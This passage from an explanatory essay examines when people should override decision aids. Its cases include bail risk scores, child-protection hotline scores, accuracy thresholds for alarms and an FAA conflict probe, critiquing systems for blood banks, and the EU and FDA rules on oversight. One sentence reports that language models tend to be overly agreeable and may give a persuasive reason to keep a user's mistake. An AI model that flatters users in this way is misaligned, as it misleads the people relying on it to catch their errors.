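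Judges in this court also had little chance to learn anything the algorithm had left out. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and usually included no questions from the judge. A judge who talked to defendants at length might learn more facts that justify overriding the algorithm, or might just hear more irrelevant information.

The argument against overriding a recommendation also assumes that the formula is good. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it. An early analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), suggests that the score's recommendations may be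 harsher than necessary. If so, a judge who followed every recommendation could have jailed people for no benefit.

### Overrides in child protection

The best field evidence for overriding recommendations comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county began giving its child-abuse hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report. Because of the fault, some inputs were miscalculated, and staff saw the wrong score for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and examined how staff had responded.

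Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff sent an investigator to nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher than the displayed one, compared with about 30% of the rest. The findings supported these choices. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, where the system called for an investigation unless a supervisor agreed to skip it. Staff investigated 66% of all reports at that level, but only 57% of those mistakenly scored that high.

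The hotline workers had heard or read the report, and they could look up the family's records in a database that still held the correct values. They had also done the job without a score before 2016, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether newer staff would do as well. The workers may not have realised that the software was faulty. They may just have given weight to a worrying call, and an override based on independent evidence requires nothing more. The study mostly measures decisions against the corrected score, so it is stronger evidence that people can compensate for a software fault than that they can make better decisions than a working model.

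Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with 4,681 participants to test a working model that predicted a child's chance of removal to foster care. Teams of social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, they could consult the model's score and were free to ignore it. Children whose teams had the score made 29% fewer hospital visits for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation did not change.

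The teams did not achieve this by investigating more of the high-scoring children. Their notes show that, with the score available, they paid more attention to new details in the report and to which adult had custody, which the score did not cover. Since the score already summarised the family's history, the workers may have had more time for everything else. They also identified some high-scoring children who were at low risk of harm.

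The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how such a group would have fared. The teams that had the score compared well with even an optimistic estimate, but the figures are imprecise. The trial is strong evidence that the score helped these workers, but weaker evidence that it helped when they departed from the score.

The two settings differ partly in how much the decision-maker could learn beyond the aid's data. The hotline workers and social workers had a new report about the child, which the scores left out. The bail judges had a short document, much of which the algorithm had already used. The good judges show that even a short document can contain useful facts, but most of their colleagues read the same one and made worse choices than a coin flip would have. These judges also had little chance to discover their mistakes, because a judge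 who jails someone the algorithm would have released never learns whether that person would have come back to court.

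## Why no single error rate is acceptable everywhere

The nurse, the hotline worker and the bail judge each had to assess one recommendation at a time, after somebody else had decided to give them the aid. A fixed minimum accuracy would make that decision easier, because buyers could rule out any aid that fell below it. Human-factors researchers have looked for such a minimum, and their best-known estimate is 70%.

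### The 70% estimate

*The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) pooled 35 data points from 20 studies of aids that report a state of the world, such as collision warnings in cars. When an aid's reliability was below about 0.70, its users tended to do worse than people with no aid.

Each data point compared people who had an imperfect aid with people who did the same task alone. Wickens and Dixon scored it 1 if the aid made performance statistically significantly better, −1 if it made performance significantly worse, and 0 if the difference could be chance. A few points got 2 or −2 because the study had tested several levels of reliability, and performance at one level was significantly better or worse than at another that already differed from working alone. They plotted the scores against reliability and fitted a straight line, which crossed zero at a reliability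 of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.77). Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) explain this scoring in *Separation Management* and count 16 studies instead of 20.

That interval describes where the line crosses zero on average, so a particular aid above 77% may not help and one below 63% may not harm. The scoring also discards information, because a tiny benefit in a large study counts as 1 and a big benefit in a small study may count as 0.

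Wickens and Dixon also found that reliability mattered more when people had a heavy workload. Someone doing several tasks at once has less time to check an aid, so she gains more from a good one and loses more from a bad one.

Other researchers have arrived at different figures. In *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks*, Xu, Ma and colleagues asked people to recognise types of vehicle using an automatic system. The system helped them when it was right 90% or 70% of the time. When it was right 50% of the time, it hindered them slightly, though that difference could have been due to chance. The researchers estimated that the system would neither help nor hinder if it were right about 55% of the time. However, the system helped people work faster without improving their overall accuracy, so a buyer who wants fewer mistakes cannot use 55% as a minimum.

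Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, give a threshold of around 75%. They rely partly on the pooled analysis that produced the 70% figure, so the two estimates are not independent.

### A conflict probe that was 96% or 19% accurate

Rein and colleagues helped the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) evaluate a conflict probe, a program that projects aircraft paths up to 20 minutes ahead and warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft will come too close. The warnings appeared only on a secondary display. The FAA was considering adding them to the main radar screen, but controllers generally thought the probe gave too many false alerts. The researchers therefore asked whether a valid minimum accuracy existed for such a tool, and whether the probe met it.

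They repeated the pooled analysis with stricter methods, using 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Instead of scoring each comparison by significance, they used the size of the aid's effect, $d$, measured in standard deviations of performance. The fitted line was

$$d = 7.11\,r - 4.64,$$

where $r$ is reliability, so the effect is zero at $r \approx 0.65$. This is close to the earlier 0.70, but when the researchers redrew their sample of comparisons a million times, the 95% interval for the crossing point stretched from 0.39 to 0.72.

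Reliability accounted for only 24% of the variation in the aids' effects on performance. In an artificial search task, an aid that was right 67% of the time improved performance by about three standard deviations. In a simulated flight, an aid that was right 60% of the time lowered performance by more than two standard deviations. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made people perform worse, and both came from one research group with similar tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that without those two studies there would be no crossing point between help and harm to estimate.

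They also had trouble deciding how accurate the probe was. FAA engineers had replayed recorded traffic from the Washington control centre, shifting the flight times so that some aircraft would conflict. They counted a conflict when two aircraft came within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Their test set contained every pair that came within 25 miles and 4,000 feet. On this set, the best version of the probe was 96.4% reliable if every case where it correctly gave no alert counted as a success, but only 19.2% if those cases were excluded.

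These invented counts for 10,000 pairs come close to the Washington results:

| | Conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|
| The probe warned | 86 | 350 |
| The probe stayed silent | 9 | 9,555 |

The probe is right about 9,641 of the 10,000 pairs (86 correct warnings and 9,555 correct silences), or 96.4%. Without the correct silences, it is right about 86 of 445, or 19.3%, although its warnings are the same. The first figure includes silence about aircraft 24 miles apart, which no controller would have worried about. The second leaves out even silence about pairs that looked dangerous but were safe. If 500 of the correct silences were about pairs close enough to concern a controller, a fair figure would be 586 of 945, or 62%. Anyone could make the probe pass or fail a 65% test by choosing which pairs to include.

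The experiments behind the 65% figure have the same problem. In some of them, correct silences made up as much as 95% of the events, and in others the researchers reported none. The crossing point therefore combines results that were counted in several different ways.

Rein and colleagues could not identify a clear accuracy criterion. Only one of the 12 studies concerned air traffic control, and most participants were not experts in the task. The researchers recommended asking controllers which pairs of aircraft matter to them, then testing different levels of reliability in a realistic simulation.

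*Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016) describes an FAA simulation in which eight controllers were to use a conflict probe at several levels of reliability. An error in the setup kept the relevant settings the same in every session, and the probe was less reliable than the one already in service. Even so, when it was on the main screen, the controllers took less than half as long on average to correct a poor altitude instruction. However, observers rated the controllers' awareness of the traffic slightly lower in some of these sessions, because the controllers tended to react to the probe instead of looking for conflicts themselves.

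The controllers also disagreed with the engineers about what a false alert was. The older version's many yellow alerts, which marked less certain conflicts, distracted them. But when two aircraft were due to pass about 6 miles apart, one controller wondered why the probe had not marked them in red. The probe was correct not to show an alert under the 5-mile definition. In the debriefing, several controllers asked for alerts about such near-conflicts, and their preferred distances ranged from 5.5 to 8 miles. An alert for two aircraft due to pass 7 miles apart would be useful to some of them and a nuisance to others.

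### Why the break-even point moves

A short calculation explains why the search for one minimum was unlikely to succeed. Take a task with two possible answers. Let $h$ be the chance that the user is right without the aid, $a$ the chance that she accepts its advice when it is right, and $o$ the chance that she corrects it when it is wrong. If the aid's reliability is $r$, her accuracy with the aid is

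$$r\,a + (1-r)\,o.$$

The aid breaks even when this equals $h$, which gives

$$r = \frac{h-o}{a-o}.$$

Suppose a user accepts 95% of right advice and corrects 40% of wrong advice, about the same correction rate as the used-car buyers. If she is right 70% of the time alone, the aid's break-even reliability is (0.70 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or about 55%. If she is right 85% of the time alone, it is (0.85 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or about 82%. With an aid that is right in 70% of cases, she would be right 78.5% of the time in both scenarios, a gain of 8.5 percentage points in the first and a loss of 6.5 in the second.

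Rein and colleagues suspected that experienced air traffic controllers, who already perform well, might do worse with an aid that is right 80% or even 90% of the time. If a controller is right 92% of the time on her own and treats advice as the users above did, an aid must be about 95% reliable to help her. A minimum reliability based on experiments with students would be far too low for her.

Some users will not benefit from any aid. Even with a perfect aid, accuracy cannot rise above $a$, the share of right advice that the user accepts. The car buyers accepted only 72% of the right advice they received. Someone who accepted right advice at that rate, but was right 75% of the time alone, would be less accurate with a perfect aid than without one.

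The calculation also accounts for what Wickens and Dixon found about workload. Each extra 10 points of reliability adds $10(a-o)$ points to the user's accuracy, which is 5.5 points for the users above. If a user under heavy workload corrects only 10% of wrong advice, the same 10 points of reliability add 8.5 points. Heavy workload can raise or lower the break-even point, because it can also make the user worse at the task alone. If the user who was right 85% of the time alone falls to 60% under heavy workload, her break-even point drops from 0.82 to 0.59. If she stays at 85%, it rises to 0.88.

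When there are more than two possible answers, a user can reject wrong advice and still choose wrongly, as when a physician replaces one wrong diagnosis with another. So $o$ must count only the cases in which the user ends up with the right answer. The formula also weights all errors equally and holds $a$ and $o$ fixed whatever the aid's reliability.

That last assumption is probably false. Schuler and Yang, in *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors*, pooled up to 68 data points from eight publications. The participants had a second task and followed the aid without checking the underlying data. For each 10-point rise in an aid's reliability, they followed its output about 8 points more often. Users of a better aid will therefore probably accept more of its right advice and correct less of its wrong advice. A buyer who measures $o$ with a mediocre aid will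 overestimate how often users will correct a good one.

At the other extreme, a user could ignore a poor aid completely. She would then be right with probability $h$ whatever it recommended, so the aid could waste her time but not make her less accurate. Aids below the break-even point do harm only because people keep following them. Wickens and Colcombe write that people may do this even when they would perform better by ignoring the advice.

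### What an average hides

A brittle aid's reliability differs so much between kinds of case that its overall figure can mislead a buyer even when it is accurate. Imagine an aid that is right in 95% of routine cases, which make up 95% of the total, and in 30% of unusual ones. Its overall reliability is

$$0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.30 = 91.75\%.$$

Suppose an error in a routine case does 1 unit of harm and an error in an unusual case does 20, as when missing a common disease means a second appointment and missing a rare one kills the patient. In 40,000 cases, the aid makes 1,900 errors in routine cases, which do 1,900 units of harm, and 1,400 in unusual cases, which do 28,000. The unusual cases, one in twenty of the total, account for about 94% of the harm.

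Suppose the manufacturer has money for one improvement. It can raise the aid's reliability from 95% to 99% on routine cases, or from 30% to 60% on unusual ones.

| | Overall reliability | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Current aid | 91.75% | 29,900 |
| Better on routine cases | 95.55% | 28,380 |
| Better on unusual cases | 93.25% | 17,900 |

The first improvement results in higher overall reliability but reduces the loss by only 5%, while the second reduces it by 40%. A buyer who compares the two products by overall reliability will choose the wrong one.

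These losses assume that the user accepts all the advice. Suppose instead that she makes the final decision, again accepting 95% of right advice and correcting 40% of wrong advice. Without the advice, she is right in 85% of routine cases and 70% of unusual ones.

| | Routine errors (cost 1 each) | Unusual errors (cost 20 each) | Accuracy | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User without the aid | 5,700 | 600 | 84.25% | 17,700 |
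| User with the aid | 2,945 | 870 | 90.5% | 20,345 |

The aid raises her accuracy by about 6 points but makes the outcome 15% worse. Its overall reliability of 91.75% is well above every minimum researchers have proposed, but its reliability on unusual cases is far below her break-even point. With the aid, she makes 270 more of the more serious errors, and these outweigh the 2,755 less serious ones it prevents. If she used the aid only for routine cases, the loss would fall to 14,945, but she would have to recognise which cases are unusual.

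Whether the aid is worth having depends on how much worse an unusual error is than a routine one. If it were 5 times as bad instead of 20, the aid would be worth having, because the loss would be 7,295 with it and 8,700 without it. Two hospitals with identical patients and staff could therefore reach opposite conclusions if this ratio differed between them.

### Misses and false alarms

Two alarms with the same reliability can also make different kinds of error. Wickens and Colcombe tested this with student pilots, who simulated steering by keeping a cursor inside a target while they watched a small traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. An alert helped them monitor the traffic. Its errors were evenly split in one experiment, and in the other the designers had made it more cautious.

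| In 80 encounters | Balanced alert | Cautious alert |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts it signalled | 36 | 42 |
| Conflicts it missed | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms | 10 | 16 |
| Safe encounters in which it stayed silent | 24 | 18 |
| Reliability | 75% | 75% |

With the cautious alert, pilots responded less readily to alarms, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the steering task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers can justify some extra false alarms because misses seem to be harmful.

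Misses and false alarms disrupt the user's attention at different times. If an alarm often misses things, she cannot trust it when it is quiet, so she keeps checking the raw data and neglects her other work. If it often sounds for nothing, she can ignore it while it is quiet, but she reacts slowly when it sounds. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) found both effects by tracking where people looked during simulated drone flights. The aids were right 60% of the time. The one that tended to miss faults drew people's eyes away from the ground, and the one that tended to give false alarms delayed their response to its alerts.

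In a simulated flight study by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, included in Rein and colleagues' pooled data, false alarms by contrast did more harm than misses, perhaps because there were so many of them. The study tested two aids that were each right 60% of the time. One caught every event but also sounded in 80% of the safe cases. The other never gave a false alarm but caught only 20% of events. The first aid lowered performance by more than two standard deviations on both reported measures. The second lowered performance by about one standard deviation on one measure and, by a rough estimate, raised it slightly on the other.

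So the better balance depends on how far the designers go and on the base rate. More than half of the encounters in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments were conflicts. If only one encounter in a hundred were a conflict, as is more likely in well-managed airspace, about one in 50 of the cautious alert's alarms would be right, and pilots might start to ignore it. The consequences of the two errors matter as well, as they did for the vaccine freezer. A drone operator who ignores a false alarm loses a few seconds, while a ward that gets dozens of false alarms in a night may wake every patient.

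### What regulators ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to achieve a level of accuracy appropriate to their purpose, rather than a fixed minimum. Providers must declare that level, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automatic output, and disregard or override that output.

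These duties do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. National Law Review lists medical devices and machinery among these products, so the later date will apply to many clinical decision aids.

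The US Food and Drug Administration's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), addresses the narrower question of which programs that advise health professionals fall outside the agency's device rules. Under a 2016 law, such a program does not count as a medical device if it meets four criteria. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (Cooley, 2026) explains that one of them excludes software that analyses medical images. The fourth requires that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

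According to CITI Program, which trains research staff, the agency expects clinicians to be shown what data the developers used, whether those data represent the intended patients, how the software performed in clinical validation, and what its known limitations are. The output should also point out missing or unusual inputs in the case at hand. According to the guidance, people rely too heavily on automated suggestions when they are in a hurry. National Law Review reports that the agency now considers time pressure and the degree of automation when it applies the fourth criterion. Software that advises patients or their carers generally counts as a device, because the exemption covers only software that supports health professionals.

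Both sets of rules give users information they need to judge a recommendation, which a minimum accuracy of 70% or 90% alone would not do. But the earlier evidence points to weaknesses in them. A provider can honestly declare 91.75% accuracy and still conceal 30% accuracy on unusual cases, unless it has to report the two separately. Reviewing the basis for a recommendation will not reveal a fact that the basis leaves out, which is why the airline pilots who checked the suggested route for turbulence found nothing wrong. Awareness of overreliance also has limits, since the physicians in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice despite their training. To find out whether oversight works, a regulator would have to ask for a trial that measures how often users correct wrong advice.

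### Setting a minimum for one purpose

A hospital that buys a decision aid has to specify the required accuracy in the contract, and "an appropriate level of accuracy" is hard to enforce. Even a rough minimum may be better than none, because without one a salesman can defend any product by saying that the acceptable error rate depends on the circumstances. The hospital can set a firm number if it first states the task, the users and the consequences of each error.

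Suppose it wants an aid that marks possible fractures on wrist X-rays. It begins by having its own doctors read a set of X-rays without help. Junior doctors in the emergency department are right 70% of the time, and radiologists 85%. It then gives both groups advice that includes some deliberate errors, and finds that they accept 95% of the right advice and correct 40% of the wrong advice. The juniors' break-even point is therefore 55%, but the hospital wants a real improvement, to at least 80%. It puts this target in the formula in place of $h$:

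$$r = \frac{0.80-0.40}{0.95-0.40} \approx 0.73.$$

An aid that is right in 75% of cases would meet this requirement and bring the juniors' accuracy to about 81%. The hospital should not give the same aid to its radiologists, because their accuracy would fall from 85% to 81%.

If a missed fracture does more harm than an unnecessary plaster cast, the hospital should set separate minimums for the share of fractures the aid detects and the share of sound wrists it leaves unmarked. It should also set separate minimums for kinds of cases on which the aid may perform differently, such as children, whose growing bones look different on an X-ray. If children make up 5% of patients, a random test of 1,000 X-rays will contain only about 50 of theirs. If the aid gets 15 of those right, its true accuracy on children could be anywhere from about 19% to 44%, which is low enough to reject it for them. A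 result closer to the minimum would leave the hospital unsure, so it should collect extra children's X-rays for the test.

The resulting figure of 73% applies only to these doctors and these patients. Another hospital can copy the method but has to measure its own staff. The first hospital has to test again when the manufacturer updates the aid, or when the junior doctors have used it for so long that they check it less. No test can set a minimum for a kind of case that nobody thought to include. For those cases, the hospital depends on a doctor noticing that the X-ray looks odd.

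## Designs that keep the user's own judgment at work

A doctor may be more likely to notice that an X-ray looks odd if she reads it before she sees what the aid has marked. In *critiquing*, the user first works out her own solution, then the aid comments on it, and she decides what to do about the comments. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006) distinguishes a program that does this, called a "critic", from an expert system, which takes in only the problem and returns a solution.

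### How a critic checks the user's work

Researchers at Ohio State University tested critiquing on a task from blood banks. Before a transfusion, a technologist must check whether the patient's blood contains antibodies that would attack the donor's red cells. According to *Computers to aid blood typing*, there are more than 400 unusual antibodies to consider, and the equipment the blood bank uses to find them could determine whether a patient recovers quickly or faces prolonged sickness or death.

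The technologist mixes the patient's plasma with a set of red-cell samples whose surface markers she knows. If a sample carrying the marker K does not react, the patient probably has no antibody against K, so she crosses that antibody off her list. Smith, Obradovich and colleagues (1998), in *Design concepts underlying the use of an expert system*, say the task is hard because the data are noisy and one antibody can mask another.

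Suppose a patient has antibodies against both K and E, and every sample that carries E happens to carry K too. An antibody against K explains all the reactions, so the technologist writes down that answer alone. A critic that has followed her work on the screen compares it with its own rules, which can reveal several kinds of fault:

- A slip, such as crossing off the wrong antibody with a careless click.
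- An omission. Here, she never ruled out the antibody against E.
- A skipped step, such as not testing whether the patient's own cells carry K, which would make an antibody against K unlikely.
- A conflict with the data, such as a reaction in a sample that does not carry K.

The critic flags the omission. The technologist can then test a sample that carries E but not K, or keep her answer if she has a good reason.

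Irandoust distinguishes two ways a program can find faults in a user's solution. A comparative critic works out its own solution and reports where the user's differs. ATTENDING, a program for anaesthetists, did this by breaking the user's plan into goals and subgoals and checking each against its own. An analytical critic tests the user's solution against a set of requirements without producing its own. JANUS, a program for kitchen designers, could not design a kitchen itself but checked the user's design against rules about which units should not stand next to each other.

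### Why gaps in the critic's knowledge do less harm

An analytical critic can be useful with very little knowledge. For example, a spelling checker can find errors in a letter even though it can't write one. If its dictionary lacks a word, it underlines that word even when the spelling is correct, and the writer ignores the underline.

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) argue in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* that users of a critic also have a basis for judging the computer's reasoning, because they do the task themselves. Suppose a patient's antibody is so weak that it fails to react with one sample carrying its marker. A program that crosses off antibodies on request applies the usual rule, removes the correct answer and returns a tidy list. A critic with the same faulty rule warns the technologist that she has not crossed that antibody off, but she has seen the faint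 reactions in the other samples and knows why she left it on.

A rough calculation shows how much better a technologist could do when a program critiques her answer than when it supplies one. Suppose that, on cases outside the program's knowledge, she would be right 70% of the time alone and the program's own answers are always wrong. If the program supplies an answer and she corrects it 40% of the time, her accuracy is 40%. If it instead critiques her answers, suppose it wrongly objects to 30% of her right ones and she gives in to a third of those objections. Her accuracy then falls by 7 percentage points, to 63%.

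The advantage disappears if mistaken objections lead her to abandon more than about 43% of her right answers, which takes her below 40%. That could happen if the critic objects constantly and the user nearly always gives in. The calculation also assumes that she works as carefully as she would alone. If she gets used to submitting a quick guess and relying on the critic to find the problems, she will be poorly prepared for cases in which it raises no objection.

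### The blood-bank experiments

The Ohio State group first compared the two designs in a pilot study of 32 certified medical technologists, *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, posted online in 2020). In one design the computer completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked, and in the other it critiqued her as she did the whole analysis herself. Technologists made 29% more errors with the first design than with the critiquing design.

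The pilot compared two kinds of help, so it does not show whether either was better than none. The 1995 study compared a group of technologists who used a critiquing system called AIDA with a group who had no decision support. Across four cases, the group using AIDA made significantly fewer misdiagnoses (p < 0.000005).

The critic, AIDA, was not fully competent to handle one of the four cases. Technologists who had it still did better on that case, but chance could plausibly explain the difference, which Guerlain and colleagues call a "trend".

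This is weaker evidence than the tiny p-value for all four cases might suggest, because that figure mostly reflects cases within the critic's scope. But a small study can easily fail to confirm a large benefit on a single case. If 8 of 16 people misdiagnosed a case without help and 3 of 16 did so with a critic, the error rate would have fallen by more than half, but Fisher's exact test would still give p = 0.14. The 1995 result suggests only that an incomplete critic did no obvious harm. Showing that it helps with cases outside its scope would require testing many more of them.

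### Where critiquing runs into trouble

Critiquing takes time because the user has to do the whole task before or while the aid contributes. The airline pilots who sketched their own routes had the same problem.

Critiquing also requires a user who can do the task. Irandoust writes that designers intend critics for experts, who need to be reminded of a skill they neglected to apply, not taught it. A newcomer may have no answer to submit. Experts can also lose their skill, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people who let AI do their thinking may lose both the ability and the motivation to solve problems themselves. Critiquing should slow that loss because the user keeps practising, but if a hospital introduces it after years of automatic answers, its staff may already be out of practice.

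A comparative critic can also annoy users by flagging a good plan just because it differs from the system's own. This matters little in antibody identification, where a patient either has an antibody or does not, but two very different military plans can both be sound. Irandoust describes a system for San Francisco's water department that reduced the problem by commenting on the operator's plan and offering its own as an alternative. Seeing the system's plan brings back some of the influence of a ready-made answer, although the operator has at least made a plan first.

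A critiquing program can also raise needless objections because it lacks information about what the user was trying to do. *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records* (van der Lei, 1991) describes HyperCritic, a program that commented on how general practitioners treated high blood pressure. To avoid questioning doctors, it relied entirely on the records they already kept, so it had to infer their aims from notes written for another purpose. If a doctor avoids the usual drug because it made the patient dizzy, but records only the prescription, the program cannot detect that the choice was sensible. Van der Lei asks whether doctors might have to change how they keep records for such programs to work. If so, they would spend some of the time saved by not answering questions on writing fuller notes.

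The blood-bank results may not carry over to other kinds of diagnosis. Irandoust cites Rhein-Desel and Puppe, who doubted that critiquing would work well in complex fields such as medical diagnosis, because good criticism there requires such complex knowledge. Antibody identification is a diagnostic task, but it follows an explicit procedure, so a critiquing system can check whether the technologist has ruled out each alternative. A physician investigating tiredness has no comparable procedure to follow.

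A language model can criticise almost anything a user writes down, so much of the earlier work of encoding rules is no longer needed. But a useful critic has to disagree when the user is wrong, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models tend to be overly agreeable and to reinforce what users already believe. A technologist who asks such a model to check her answer may get a well-written reason to keep a mistake. She could reduce the risk by asking for the strongest case against her answer, though the model may then invent objections even if the answer is correct.

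### Answering first, pausing and weighing both sides

Many newer designs use one part of critiquing. In the simplest, the user records her own answer before she sees the aid's. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) class this as a "cognitive forcing" technique, meant to make people think about a case instead of just accepting a verdict.

The main benefit of answering before seeing the aid's advice is that the user can then recheck only the cases where they disagree. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the user is right 80% of the time and the aid 90%, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, they agree on 74, and the shared answer is right in 72 of those. The aid is right in 18 of the other 26, so rechecking those cases beats simply accepting its advice only if the user settles more than 69% of them correctly.

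Dermatology physicians who used the language-model system CORA answered every question alone first. Yet when either the physician or CORA was right, but not both, the physician settled on the wrong answer about a third of the time. The physicians would have done better by always accepting CORA's answer.

No group in that study saw CORA's answer first, so we can't tell from it what effect the order had. I suspect that answering first increases both kinds of override, because people who have committed to an answer have a reason to defend it whether or not it is right. But answering first may have no effect if users type in any answer just to see the aid's.

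Another design makes the user wait, perhaps for 30 seconds, before she can accept a recommendation. Ibrahim and colleagues report that added friction of this sort influences how much people rely on AI. Whether it improves decisions depends on which overrides it adds. If the aid's reliability is $r$, and a pause raises the share of wrong advice that users correct by $\Delta c$ and the share of right advice that they reject by $\Delta d$, accuracy changes by

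$$(1-r)\,\Delta c - r\,\Delta d.$$

If an aid is right 90% of the time, a pause that leads users to correct 9 percentage points more of its wrong advice, but also to reject 1 point more of its right advice, doesn't improve overall accuracy, because right advice is nine times as common. Where the aid is right only half the time, the same changes would improve accuracy, because right and wrong advice are equally common. A pause is therefore more promising when used only on unusual cases, where the aid is less reliable, than when used on every case, provided that someone can identify the unusual ones.

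The user also has to use the extra seconds well. Pilot A9 studied the weather and sketched an alternative before taking the planner's risky route. More time would have helped him only if he had used it to ask whether the forecast might be wrong.

A more radical design, called "evaluative AI", withholds the verdict and shows evidence for and against each possible answer. The user then has no verdict to override, so she cannot fall back on bad advice by default, as A9 did, but she also loses the benefit of good advice. If the aid would have been right 90% of the time and she judges the evidence correctly 80% of the time, hiding the verdict lowers her accuracy by up to 10 percentage points.

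An experiment by Warren and colleagues shows how people use evidence when they have it, although it did not test that design. The researchers asked 208 online workers to consider eight factual claims each. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two source documents that participants could click to open. Some participants also saw a written explanation of either the verdict or the system's uncertainty.

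Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the verdict was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they had a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. Participants who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations rather than the documents. If this pattern holds elsewhere, the people most likely to accept a wrong verdict are also the least likely to check it against the documents.

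A user can find a document useful and still reach the wrong conclusion. Participants also chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, so declining a verdict did not commit them to the opposite one. The experiment therefore supports giving people the evidence, but we can learn less from it about whether they would override the AI's verdict when they should.

While preparing the study, the researchers first asked people to decide whether each claim was true, with no time limit. In three trial sessions, people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study how people evaluate the AI, so they changed the question to whether to use its verdict and set a five-minute limit. A designer who wants users to judge the case for themselves could do the reverse and ask "Is this claim true?" instead of "Do you accept this verdict?"

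Listing the evidence for and against each option cannot make up for information missing from both lists. The flawed route planner could have listed "no forecast turbulence" in favour of the eastern route and "extra distance" against the western one, but it had no way to list the point that mattered, that the forecast might be wrong.

### What a user needs before she can disagree

All these designs assume that the user is able to reject the advice. The right to override is of little use without certain working conditions, and the first is practice on cases where the aid fails. Ibrahim and colleagues say that even skilled professionals accept wrong output, partly because they are poorly taught where systems tend to make errors. General warnings are a poor substitute for this practice, since the physicians in Pakistan still did worse with flawed advice after a 20-hour course.

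A haulage company could train its dispatchers on a mix of good and bad recommendations from its route planner, telling them after each decision whether they were right. The bad ones might send a tall load through a low tunnel, mark a closed road as open, or send a van full of eggs over potholes. If half the exercises contain errors, the dispatchers may come to expect the planner to be wrong half the time, so the trainer should also tell them how often it fails in real use. This practice teaches people to recognise failures that somebody has already found. It may also teach them the habit of looking for missing facts, but that is harder to test.

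Users also need access to the raw data. The child-protection workers in Allegheny County could compensate for miscalculated scores partly because the correct records were still in another database. Access also has to be easy. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people could follow links to an AI system's sources but opened one only 22–28% of the time. Warren's team put the source documents inside its own interface partly so that people could check them without leaving the task.

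A manager can in effect remove the right to override a decision aid by setting a pace of work that leaves too little time to check its advice. If a nurse receives 200 warnings in an eight-hour shift and needs three minutes to check each one, checking them all would take ten hours. She will have to accept or dismiss many of them without checking them, even if hospital policy requires her to use her own judgment.

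She also needs the authority to disagree without being punished when a reasonable decision turns out badly. The clinic's nurse was right to leave the vaccine in the freezer after a normal thermometer reading, but about one time in 28 that choice will lose $2,000 worth of vaccine. If her manager blames her for that loss and never asks about needless moves, she will sensibly protect herself by obeying every alarm instead of using her judgment.

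Such pressures come from the organisation and can differ even when the technology is the same. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's CSET, compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's AEGIS combat system. It concludes that organisations can use the same tools very differently, and that training, procedures and policies influence how far people defer to automation. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that an organisation that treats its aid as the authority signals to users that oversight is unnecessary.

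Finally, somebody has to fix the aid when users find a fault. For each override, the company should record the advice, the user's decision, the reason for it and, where possible, the outcome. If twelve dispatchers in a month write "load too high for tunnel", the designers know to add a field for height. With only a count of twelve overrides, a manager might tell dispatchers to follow the aid more often. The company should also tell dispatchers what it changed, because someone who has reported the same fault five times and seen no change will probably stop writing reasons.

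### What override records leave out

These records are good at revealing faults, but when the outcome of the rejected option is unknown, they can badly mislead anyone who uses them to decide whether users override too much.

Suppose a bank uses an aid that recommends which loans to grant. The aid recommends approving 1,000 applications, and the loan officers refuse 100 of them. Of the 900 applicants who get a loan, 45 default. The officers may have refused applicants who were unusually likely to default, or they may have chosen at random.

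| | Officers picked out bad risks | Officers picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Loans granted | 900 | 900 |
| Defaults on those loans | 45 | 45 |
| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | 30 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

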